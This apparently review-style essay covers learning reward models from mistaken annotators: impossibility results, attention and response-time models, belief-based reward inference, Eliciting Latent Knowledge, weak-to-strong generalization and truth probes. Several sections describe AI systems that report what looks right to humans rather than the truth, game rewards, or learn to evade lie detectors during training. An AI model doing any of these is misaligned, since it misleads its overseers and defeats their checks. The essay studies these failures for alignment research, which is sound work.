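| Prefers falsehoods, suspects that this is one | −2 | 0.29 | 0 | 2 |

Only the first two annotators would switch to the true answer. The last annotator differs from the first by having −w in place of w and 1 − q in place of q. These changes leave w(2q − 1) the same on every question, so we could never distinguish the two from their labels on other topics.

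Scientists with several explanations for the same data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair of planner and reward function, and they argue that it favors the wrong pairs. Suppose the simplest pair that fits the data has a program K characters long. A few more characters run the planner on the reward function to produce the behavior, and a few more turn that behavior into one of the absurd pairs. The absurd pair's program is therefore barely longer than K. The mirror image of a sensible pair needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

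A sensible pair probably needs a much longer program because it has to specify how strong each bias is, though this is a conjecture. In one experiment, for example, an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The rest of the argument assumes an ordinary programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right pair had the shortest program. Penalizing slow programs doesn't help, because the absurd pairs can run almost as fast as a program that just reproduces the behavior.

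Developers can still hope to infer what people want, since nobody seriously thinks that annotators hate everything they choose. But developers have to make some assumptions about annotators, no matter how many labels they collect or how flexible a network they train.

### Assumptions and extra data that narrow the choice

Every day, people infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. "Annotators prefer true explanations to false ones" is one such assumption. It rules out the last row of the table but not the other three.

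Extra data can narrow these down. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob and calls his bet. She may want the money and think she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think he has the better hand. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help, because she could no longer be mistaken about who will win. Similarly, a developer could explain the Earth's tilt to annotators and ask them to choose again. Those in the first two rows would change their answer, but the one who prefers the readable answer would not. The new labels would make a belief model unnecessary for that pair, so this is worth doing only if what the developer learns about these people's values also holds for pairs where nobody can supply the facts.

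*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested other assumptions on simulated people who moved around small grids with rewarding and harmful squares. Most had a fault, such as shortsightedness or overconfidence about where a step would take them. A neural network learned how these people chose moves to suit the rewards, and the researchers then searched for the rewards that best explained each person's moves. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. In one version, the network learned from tasks whose rewards the researchers already knew. Another version started with a network trained to imitate a perfectly rational agent, which assumes that people are close to rational.

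The reward columns in the next table give the share of the possible reward that an AI system would earn for the person if it acted on the inferred values.

| How the method treated the planner | Reward, average of 12 simulated people | Reward, rational person | Moves predicted correctly, rational person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assumed rationality with random noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
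| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned it from a near-rational start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned it with neither aid | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method in the last row was the best at predicting what the rational person would do but almost useless for finding out what they wanted. This result should worry developers who check a reward model only by how well it predicts new labels, because they would have picked the worst method.

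The choice of assumption also mattered greatly. When the researchers replaced the network with an exact calculation that assumed perfect rationality, the reward rose to 98% for the rational person but was about 9% for a person who acted with random noise. These people and tasks were much simpler than real annotators and requests, but there is little reason to expect a wrong assumption to do less harm in harder cases.

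A task with known rewards could be a quiz that pays annotators for correct answers. The developer then knows that they are trying to answer correctly, so their answers reveal what they believe. An annotator who picks the distance explanation on the quiz probably believed it when labeling too, while the annotator in the third row would pick the tilt. This still assumes that people hold the same beliefs during both tasks and don't think harder when money is at stake.

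If the developer knows what mistake a person is making, the mistake can even make the person's values easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever reward they prefer, so their route doesn't show their preference. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer, so the developer can tell which one it is.

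### When a close vote hides a large difference

Annotators also overlook things. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, starts from the fact that a near-even vote can mean either that two answers are about equally good or that the difference between them is hard to see. In the proposed model, the log-odds of choosing one answer over another are

default + m × value gap.

The value gap is how much better one answer is than the other in the annotator's considered judgment, after taking in everything relevant. Attention, m (β in Xing's notation), is near zero when the difference is hard to notice and larger when it is obvious. The default is a pull unrelated to that judgment, for instance from the answers' order or format. Attention works like the multiplier for annotators' competence, but it varies from pair to pair. The idea comes from rational inattention, an economic theory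 in which people gather only as much information as is worth the effort. Xing treats the formula as a simplification that the theory inspired but doesn't strictly imply.

Two pairs of medical answers with no default can get the same vote split despite very different value gaps. In the first pair, the answers differ slightly in tone, so the gap is 0.1, and m is 1 because anyone can notice the difference. In the second, one answer recommends a dangerous dose, so the gap is 2, but m is only 0.05 because hardly anyone checks doses. The log-odds are 0.1 for both pairs, so the better answer in each gets 52.5% of the votes. A Bradley–Terry reward model would therefore give the dangerous dose no more weight than the difference in tone.

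When there is no default, enough labels will eventually show which answer is better, but low attention greatly increases the number needed. With a value gap of 1 and m = 1, Xing's bound requires at least 4 labels to identify the better answer with no more than a 5% chance of error. At m = 0.1, it requires at least 325. A default can also make the labels favor the worse answer. At m = 0.1, if sounding more confident adds 0.3 to the log-odds of the answer with the dangerous dose, that answer gets 55% of the votes however many people vote.

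Xing proves that vote shares can't separate values, attention and defaults. For any values and any levels of attention, setting each pair's default to

log-odds − m × value gap

reproduces the votes exactly. Assuming that there are no defaults helps only a little. Any set of values that ranks each pair as the majority did still fits, with m equal to the log-odds divided by the value gap. The votes then show which of two answers is better, but not by how much.

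### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

When attention differs between pairs, Bradley–Terry training can rank answers wrongly even if the majority is right about every pair. Xing's example has three answers, A, B and C, with true values 2, 1 and 0 and no defaults. In the table, ε is a small positive number.

| Pair | Value gap | Attention | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε |
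| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε |

This could happen if B and C are plain answers with an obvious difference in quality, while A is technical and hard to compare with either. No set of scores fits these votes, because if A leads B by ε and B leads C by 5ε, A should lead C by 6ε, but it leads by only ε.

Training therefore settles on a compromise in which each answer's predicted share of wins matches its actual share. Fix C's score at 0, and write x and y for the scores of A and B. When gaps are small, win rates rise in proportion to the log-odds, so if annotators see each pair equally often, the conditions for A and B are

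(x − y) + x = ε + ε

(y − x) + y = −ε + 5ε.

The solution is x = 8/3 ε and y = 10/3 ε, which puts B first. B gains from its easy wins over C, while A gets too little credit for being better than both.

At ε = 0.2, A wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the others, and B beats C 73% of the time. The exact scores are about 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C. If a system starts by giving the three answers equally often, then after training at β = 3 it would give B 54% of the time and A only 38%. This happens even with unlimited labels and no false beliefs among annotators. A developer could avoid it by keeping the win rates for each pair instead of reducing them to scores, since A beats both B and C more often than not. But the win rates still wouldn't show that A's advantage over C is twice its advantage over B.

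### What votes and response times reveal about attention

If attention varies in this way, real votes should contain cycles like this one, which no set of scores can fit. Xing looked for them in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. Dropping ties and pairs of language models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the weighted sum of squares of the log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would rarely reach 4.2% (p = 0.008).

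The votes therefore probably contain a real pattern that scores don't capture, but it is small and provides little evidence about attention. Different users asked different questions, so pooling their votes could also produce cycles, for example if one model is better at code and another at essays. The result weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06), and it lost significance when the analysis also included pairs with few votes. The test also gave one score to each language model, while a reward model scores individual answers.

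Response times could provide information that votes don't. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but almost none about how much closer. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. How strongly choices responded to the same difference also varied sixfold between participants, so m varied greatly between people, at least in this task.

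Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give a theoretical reason to record how long annotators take to choose. When one answer is far better, nearly everyone picks it, so their choices barely show how much better it is. For simple reward functions, they show that the error of a reward model trained on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth. Their result assumes that people accumulate evidence until it reaches a threshold, so they choose faster when their preference is stronger. They tested the method on preferences between images.

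Response times have been less useful on real comparisons of language-model answers. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, ranked each annotator's choices by speed and trained a reward model to give larger score gaps to faster ones. With simulated response times, this method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% as much data. But on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 crowdworkers, response times did not indicate how strong a preference was. The researchers suspect that this was because annotators also spent time justifying and categorizing their choices. Ranking pairs by how well four annotators agreed worked better, and raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points. One risk of using agreement is that annotators may agree because they share a misconception.

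Even an accurate measurement of response time shows only how hard the choice felt. An annotator who overlooks the dangerous dose sees two similar answers and may take as long as on a real tie. An annotator who is sure of the distance explanation will choose it quickly, so a method that treats speed as strength of preference would increase the false answer's lead. Developers might be able to use response times to find pairs that annotators struggled with, but not to find mistakes annotators made on choices that felt easy.

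### Recovering values when the developer knows what annotators noticed

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré assume that the developer already has a good model of what annotators noticed, and ask when this is enough to recover the annotators' values. Their method requires only features, which are general properties of an output that the annotator cares about, whereas Lang's earlier method with other colleagues required the probability that the annotator assigned to every possible course of events.

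Each output has a true strength for every feature and a strength that the annotator believes it to have. The annotator also places a value on each feature. Then

true value of an output = Σ (true strength × value of the feature)

annotator's rating = Σ (believed strength × value of the feature).

The main theory assumes that annotators can give such ratings as numbers. The ambiguity is again whatever the feedback can't reveal about the annotator's values. When there is none, the ratings determine the true value of every output, and Lang and Forré call the belief model complete. For this, it is enough that the true strengths of any possible output can be written as a weighted sum of the believed strengths in the rated samples.

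Their main example is an annotator who rates code, and the believed strengths below come from that example. The ratings are for an annotator who values a vulnerability at −5, a syntax error at −2, simplicity at 1 and validity at 3. The developer doesn't know any of these values.

| Sample | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
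| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Sample 4 contains a vulnerability that the annotator missed. From its rating, the developer can tell that validity is worth 3. Sample 1 then gives 1 − 3 = −2 for a syntax error, and sample 2 gives 4 − 3 = 1 for simplicity. But because the annotator saw no vulnerabilities, the ratings are consistent with any value for a vulnerability. If the developer's method happened to assign it +5, training would teach the system to put vulnerabilities into its code.

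Sample 5 solves the problem, because here the annotator notices a vulnerability in otherwise valid code and gives it −5 + 3 = −2. The developer can work out that a vulnerability is worth −2 − 3 = −5. They can then correct the score of sample 4, where the annotator missed the flaw, from 3 to −2 without asking the annotator to look again.

Without the belief model, the same five ratings would give a worse result. Samples 4 and 5 have the same true features but ratings of 3 and −2. A method that assumed the annotator had seen everything would fit their average of 0.5 and put the value of a vulnerability at −2.5. If the annotator noticed only one vulnerability in ten, the fitted value would be −0.5, and a small gain in simplicity could outweigh a vulnerability.

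Completeness therefore requires annotators to sometimes catch each kind of flaw that matters, but not to catch every flaw. Someone who believes the distance explanation can still show how much they care about accuracy by marking down errors they recognize, such as a wrong capital city. Prior knowledge about values can replace some of the ratings. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child rates stories that vary in four features. If the developer knows that children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, the developer needs ratings for only three stories instead of four.

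These results are compatible with the impossibility proof because Lang and Forré assume that the developer knows how the annotator gets from values to ratings, which amounts to knowing the planner. The remaining difficulty is modeling the annotator's beliefs correctly. If the developer had wrongly thought that the annotator noticed the vulnerability in sample 4, the developer would have inferred from the first four ratings that vulnerabilities are worth 3 − 3 = 0 to the annotator.

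### Fitting the reward to beliefs and applying it to the truth

Nobody can list all the features that annotators care about, let alone how strongly they believe each one to be present. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activations of large neural networks instead. Earlier research found that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of these activations. The developer would need two representations of each output, one reflecting what the annotator believes about it and the other reflecting what is true. The method then has two steps:

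1. Find a weight for each activation in the belief representation so that the weighted sum predicts the annotators' ratings.
2. Apply the same weights to the truth representation to score outputs for training.

In the seasons example, the belief representation would mark the distance explanation as true, and the first step would learn that annotators reward explanations they believe. The truth representation would mark the distance explanation as false, so the second step would give it a low score. The developer would not need to name the feature "true" or find where the networks encode it.

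Lang and Forré offer three ways to obtain the belief representation. When annotators have the necessary expertise but lack information, the developer could show the network only what the annotators saw. Training would then look like ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model would learn from the partial record before seeing the full one. When annotators lack expertise, the developer could instruct or fine-tune the network to think like a typical annotator. The third option is to use a version of the network from partway through its training, which might have blind spots similar to people's.

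For the method to work, the same weighted sums of activations must translate both representations into the annotators' features. The belief representation must also vary enough across the rated samples to make the model complete. Lang and Forré call this representation the most speculative part of their proposal. A network told to think like an annotator may change its answers while its activations still track the truth, as researchers have found in some models that give false answers. If that happened here, the belief representation would mark the Earth's tilt as the right explanation of summer. The first step would then learn that annotators favor false explanations, and the second would reproduce their mistake. But one network trained to predict people's behavior in psychology experiments developed activations that also helped predict human brain activity, so imitation may sometimes change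 the internal representation too.

A developer choosing between representations of annotators' beliefs needs a test other than how well each one predicts the ratings, such as whether it predicts what annotators say when asked about the facts. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, the method that best predicted behavior inferred values that were almost useless.

The truth representation must also be accurate, which requires a network that can distinguish true claims from false ones. Lang and Forré therefore assume a very capable network. Such a network could also check answers directly, so the two-step method adds only an estimate of how much annotators care about each error.

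Comparisons cause a further difficulty because they determine scores only up to an added constant. Weights that add the same amount to every score in the belief representation may add different amounts to the scores of different outputs in the truth representation. Lang and Forré prove that this is harmless if the total strength of all features is the same for every output. Network activations don't normally have that property, and Lang and Forré leave it to experiments to show how much this matters.

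Lang and Forré's paper is entirely theoretical, and no test of the full method seems to have appeared since. They propose starting with simulated annotators whose features and beliefs are known, in environments small enough to calculate the ambiguity exactly. Researchers could then vary how much the annotators see and compare the results with ordinary RLHF. To test the belief representation itself, they suggest sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features people can interpret. A researcher could train one on the unmodified network, apply it to the network that imitates an annotator, and check whether the vulnerability the annotator missed is also absent from that network's features.

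## What reward models learn where annotators cannot judge

Lang and Forré's method relies on a network that represents both what an annotator believes and what is true. If a large model contains both, ordinary reward-model training might draw on either. The two give the same labels on questions that annotators get right, but they can differ on questions annotators can't judge, such as whether a million lines of code do what the user asked. On those questions, a reward model that drew on the truth would still give useful scores, while one that drew on annotators' beliefs would favor whatever looks right to a person.

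If reward models reliably learned what is true even where annotators were wrong, developers could leave the annotators' mistakes in the data.

### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the difficulty with a story about an AI system that controls a vault's sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. For each plan the system considers, a component called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show. People judge some of these forecast videos, and another model, in effect a reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The system then carries out the plan whose video scores best.

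Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera keeps showing it. People would approve of the video, just as OpenAI's annotators approved of the robot hand that hovered in front of the ball. But the predictor could only forecast that the camera would still show the stolen diamond by inferring that somebody would tamper with it. So the predictor contains the information people need, and the problem is how to extract it. More cameras would help, but Christiano and his coauthors don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every sensor.

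An obvious solution is to add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly in harder ones.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer.

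| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contains only scenes like those in the first two rows, so both reporters fit it perfectly. Adding scenes like the one in the last row would make matters worse if people labeled them from the video, because they would wrongly answer "yes". Christiano and colleagues point out that any such mistake favors the human simulator, which copies it.

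The same applies to a reward model trained on explanations of natural phenomena. When annotators know the science, a rule that scores the true explanation higher predicts the same labels as a rule that scores the explanation annotators would believe higher. The two rules make different predictions about the cause of summer, which 70% of annotators in the running example get wrong. Only the rule based on annotators' beliefs predicts the majority's choice there.

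### Why simplicity may not favor the translator

When several rules fit the data equally well, training often finds a simple one. The direct translator only has to read off what the predictor has already computed, but how simple that is depends on how the predictor represents the world. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor records what is at every point in space. Translation is easy in this case, because a short program can search all the points for the diamond. But if the predictor used concepts that people don't have, the translation could be long and different for every question. A human simulator would need only a model of how people interpret videos, and that model wouldn't have to grow as the predictor became more sophisticated.

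In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report, offered prizes for ways to make training produce the translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Many proposals were regularizers, extra terms in the training objective that favor one kind of solution over another.

One proposed regularizer rewards reporters whose answers vary more. An intact camera and a tampered one can produce the same video, so the human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while the translator's answers differ. However, a reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers at random. Suppose a person watching the video would put the chance of tampering at 5%. The reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and report tampering in 5% of such scenes. If its choice of scenes were unrelated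 to the actual tampering, it would catch only 5% of the thefts.

Another proposal adds a regularizer that penalizes abrupt changes in the reporter's answers, because similar events should get similar answers. A robber might raise a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of the diamond, and do it faster on each attempt, until the screen goes up between two camera frames and nobody watching the video can notice it. The human simulator's answer would then flip from "no" to "yes", although almost nothing in the room had changed. The regularizer fails if the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" would barely change the predictor's state but would reverse a fact, so an honest reporter would also have to change its answer abruptly.

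These counterexamples rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that real training would produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for strategies that work in the worst case, so they reject a strategy if they find one plausible way it could fail. Developers need other evidence to learn what usually happens.

### How many wrong labels the truth can survive

A more hopeful view is that large models may have already learned the relevant concepts before they are trained on any labels. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also represents whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of the model's existing concepts to use, and mostly correct labels might be enough for that.

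A toy calculation shows when this could work. Suppose training picks the rule with the shortest total description, counting both the bits needed to state the rule and the bits needed to list the labels that break it. Annotators are wrong on a share e of N questions. The human simulator predicts every label, including the wrong ones, while the direct translator needs a list of exceptions that takes about N × H(e) bits, where

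H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

If the human simulator takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the translator, the translator has the shorter total description as long as its list of exceptions takes fewer than 1,000 bits.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Cost of exceptions per label | Labels needed before the human simulator wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | about 88,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | about 12,400 |
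| 10% | 0.469 bits | about 2,100 |

Mostly correct labels can therefore teach honesty in this example, but collecting more of them eventually reverses the effect. Better labels delay the reversal, which would never happen if developers could remove every question that annotators get wrong.

The calculation assumes that the human simulator can predict annotators' mistakes. It can't predict misclicks, so they give it no advantage over the translator. The harm again comes from systematic errors, which it can predict. Real training doesn't minimize description length exactly, and nobody knows how many bits either rule would take in a large model, so only experiments can show which one a model learns in practice.

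### Strong models trained on weak models' labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the best-known experiments at OpenAI. They needed a student more capable than its supervisor, so they used a small language model in place of the annotator. They trained it on correct labels and had it label new examples, inevitably with mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on the small model's labels, and a second copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure of success was

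share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling 80%, a student that scored 70% would have recovered half the gap, and one that scored 62% would have recovered a tenth.

| Task | Share recovered with ordinary training | What the researchers tried next |
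|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Often above 50% for the largest students; about 25% with the weakest supervisor | Rewarding confidence raised 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors; above 40% when the gap in size was small | Training a chain of increasingly large models helped |
| Reward modeling for ChatGPT | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | The chain of models did not help |

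The student models almost always outperformed their supervisors, even though they were trained to copy the supervisors' labels. The models were from the GPT-4 family and are long out of date, but the result is still evidence against the idea that a model can only be as good as its labels.

The result for reward modeling was much weaker, and Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to systems that people can't supervise well. However, this experiment provides little evidence about whether reward models learn facts, because its "correct" labels were annotators' choices. A student that recovered the whole gap would have become better at predicting annotators' preferences, including any based on shared misconceptions. Burns and colleagues also did not train a chatbot against the reward model.

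### Did the students copy their supervisors' mistakes?

Burns and colleagues tested whether the student was imitating its supervisor. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose at first and then fell before it had finished one pass through the training data. It seemed to learn the task first and the supervisor's mistakes afterwards. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap in reward modeling, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

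They also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. A perfect student would agree with it on those 70%. If a student agrees with it on 80%, both must be wrong on at least 10% of all questions, which is a third of the supervisor's errors. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some errors.

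Larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the mistakes of small models may be hard for large models to fit, at least with limited data. In further tests with different kinds of artificial errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

People's shared misconceptions are therefore a worrying case. A small model's mistakes may follow no pattern that a larger model already represents, but language models learn from text that people wrote, so they probably represent human beliefs very well, including the mistaken belief that summer comes when the Earth is nearer the Sun. Burns and colleagues list this among the main differences between their setup and the real problem. They also note that their student models were trained on text by people who could do the tasks,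 which may have made the right answers unusually easy to draw out. A system that surpasses people would have no such examples for its most advanced abilities.

The reward for confidence, which worked well on the language benchmarks, is a term in the training objective that strengthens the student's own predictions even when they contradict the label. It helped mainly because the student copied fewer of the labels' mistakes. For example, a student that leans toward the tilt of the Earth's axis as the explanation for the seasons could keep that answer despite a wrong label. But the term strengthens whatever answer the student already favors, so it would also entrench a misconception from its pretraining text.

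### Later work on why students improve

Most theory since 2023 attributes the improvement to the teacher's mistakes that the student does not copy. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews earlier results in which the student's gain grows with the misfit between student and teacher.

Suppose two explanations are equally good, each with a true score of 1, and the student sees no relevant difference between them, so it has to give both the same score. The teacher scores them 1.6 and 0.8. The student's best fit is the average, 1.2. Adding up squared errors gives

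teacher's error: 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40

student's error: 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08

disagreement between them: 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.

The student's improvement over the teacher equals the amount by which they disagree. Suppose the teacher overrates both explanations and scores each 1.6. The student can fit these scores perfectly, so it copies the whole error and doesn't improve on the teacher. It corrects inconsistencies in the teacher's scores, but it can't correct a mistake it can reproduce using its own concepts.

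*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this kind of result to the losses used for predicting probabilities, and proves that under certain assumptions the student beats its teacher by at least the amount the two disagree. It also recommends against training for too long, because the student then fits the teacher's errors. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), other explanations give the student more capacity or stronger regularization than the teacher. That paper examines whether the student needs any such advantage, using a case where student and teacher fit the same kind of linear model and the student trains until it stops improving. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes reward learning in particular, and treats the teacher's labels as a way to draw out features that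 the strong model has already learned.

Other researchers have tried to keep bad labels out of the student's training. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses checking whether the strong model can already answer a question when deciding how to use the weak labels. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a small network learns from correctly labeled examples to predict when the teacher is right, and the student trains only on labels the network predicts are correct. Each trained student can then teach the next one.

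This kind of filtering needs some answers the developer has already checked, and it can remove a shared misconception only if those answers show where the teacher goes wrong. It is also hard to use on people, because the trust function uses the teacher's internal activations, which a developer can't read in an annotator. Stated confidence or response times might serve instead, but someone who is sure of the distance explanation would look trustworthy by both measures.

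A student model that beats its teacher on familiar questions may lose that advantage on new ones. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests this in reward models by training a strong model on a weak reward model's choices, then evaluating it on comparisons that reflect different preferences. The problem is acute in RLHF because training also moves the AI system toward unfamiliar outputs.

### Looking for the truth inside the model

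Instead of hoping that labels lead to the truth, developers could search for it in the model directly. In 2022, Collin Burns and three colleagues proposed doing this without any labels, using the fact that true answers are consistent. If a statement is true, its negation is false. They gave a language model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and trained a simple probe on its internal activations. Write p₊ for the probability that the probe gives to "yes" being correct and p₋ for the probability that it gives to "no". The probe minimizes

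(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when the probe gives one of the answers a probability of 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, so a low loss requires a feature that takes clearly opposite values for the two answers. On several datasets, probes trained this way were somewhat more accurate than the model's own answers.

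But truth isn't the only feature with this property. A probe for "most people would accept this" would give the distance explanation of summer a p₊ of 1 and a p₋ of 0, which is a perfect score. The formula also doesn't distinguish true from false, because swapping p₊ and p₋ leaves the loss unchanged. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2023 that arbitrary features can satisfy the formula. In their experiments, probes often found whatever feature stood out most. For instance, when a character in the prompt gave an opinion on each question, a probe could track that opinion.

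A stricter test would check whether answers are consistent across many related questions. Someone who believes that Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons probably also knows that Australia has winter in July, even though the two beliefs conflict. A human simulator that reproduced both beliefs would fail this test. True answers would pass, but so would answers based on a false but coherent view of the world.

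*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) develops a broader version of this idea. Its method searches for a complete set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. Predictability alone would favor labeling every answer correct, since identical labels are the easiest to predict, so the method also penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The model then trains on the resulting labels. On some tasks, including questions about common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on correct labels. For judging which answers were more helpful, it worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels.

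That is encouraging for anyone who wants reward models to track the truth, because no annotator supplied the labels. But the method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. It failed when the researchers wanted the model to learn an arbitrary personal taste, which consistency could not reveal. So even if the method works for facts, developers still have to ask people what they value. And because it succeeded on questions whose answers people already know, it is still unclear what it would find where nobody knows the answers.

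Another approach is to use a lie detector to warn annotators when a model may be deceiving them. A developer trains the detector on the model's activations while it gives answers already known to be honest or deceptive. In 2025, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave studied the effects of including such warnings in preference training. The risk is that the model learns to evade the detector and keeps lying.

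Suppose a lie earns 1 point more than the truth if nobody notices and 3 points less if the detector flags it. With a detection rate t, the average advantage of lying is

(1 − t) × 1 − t × 3 = 1 − 4t.

Lying therefore loses points on average when the detector catches more than a quarter of lies. At t = 0.9 the average loss is 2.6 points. But if training also changed the system's activations so that the detector caught only 20% of lies, lying would gain 0.2 points. Cundy and Gleave found that a model could become either honest or evasive, depending on how accurate the detector was, how closely training held the model to its starting point, and how much the model explored new answers during training. A lie detector also compares an answer only with what the model represents as true, so a model that had absorbed the seasons misconception could state it without setting off the detector.

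### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can choose which AI safety research to pursue. There is no independent truth to check research choices against, so the study used the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before these discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, about what guessing would produce. After discussion, agreement was 68% among preferences held with strong confidence. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, all with confident preferences and a score gap of at least two points. Estimated agreement with other researchers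 on these pairs is 77%.

Recordings of the discussions indicate why the experts disagreed. A language model sorted the reasons from the transcripts.

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
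| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Only about a fifth of the disagreements were plainly about values. Expectations, misreadings and ignorance of earlier work account for 49%, and all three concern what the researchers believed. These labels, like the physicist's choice of a problem, mix values with predictions about how experiments will turn out, and nobody can check most of those predictions in advance.

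### Models that disagree with the experts

The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time. The others scored as low as about 41%, and none was clearly different from guessing. With 92 pairs, the standard error for guessing is about 5 points, so if all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would typically have scored close to 60%. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. This is some evidence of real ability.

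Some of the failures had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question.

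Baig and colleagues also showed models examples of the researchers' preferences. Some models improved, but their explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model that uses such shortcuts is a crude human simulator. A reward model trained on these preferences could raise its benchmark score in the same way, without getting better at recognizing promising research.

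Newer models have not closed the gap. Sarah Wang (November 2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two newer models scored near chance in a rerun, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, scored below it. If a score below 50% isn't just bad luck, the model has picked up on something the experts also respond to, but in the opposite direction. Reversing all its choices would turn a score of 40% into 60%. The cause could be a bias, like the excessive attention to the original question, or a considered disagreement about what makes research valuable, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

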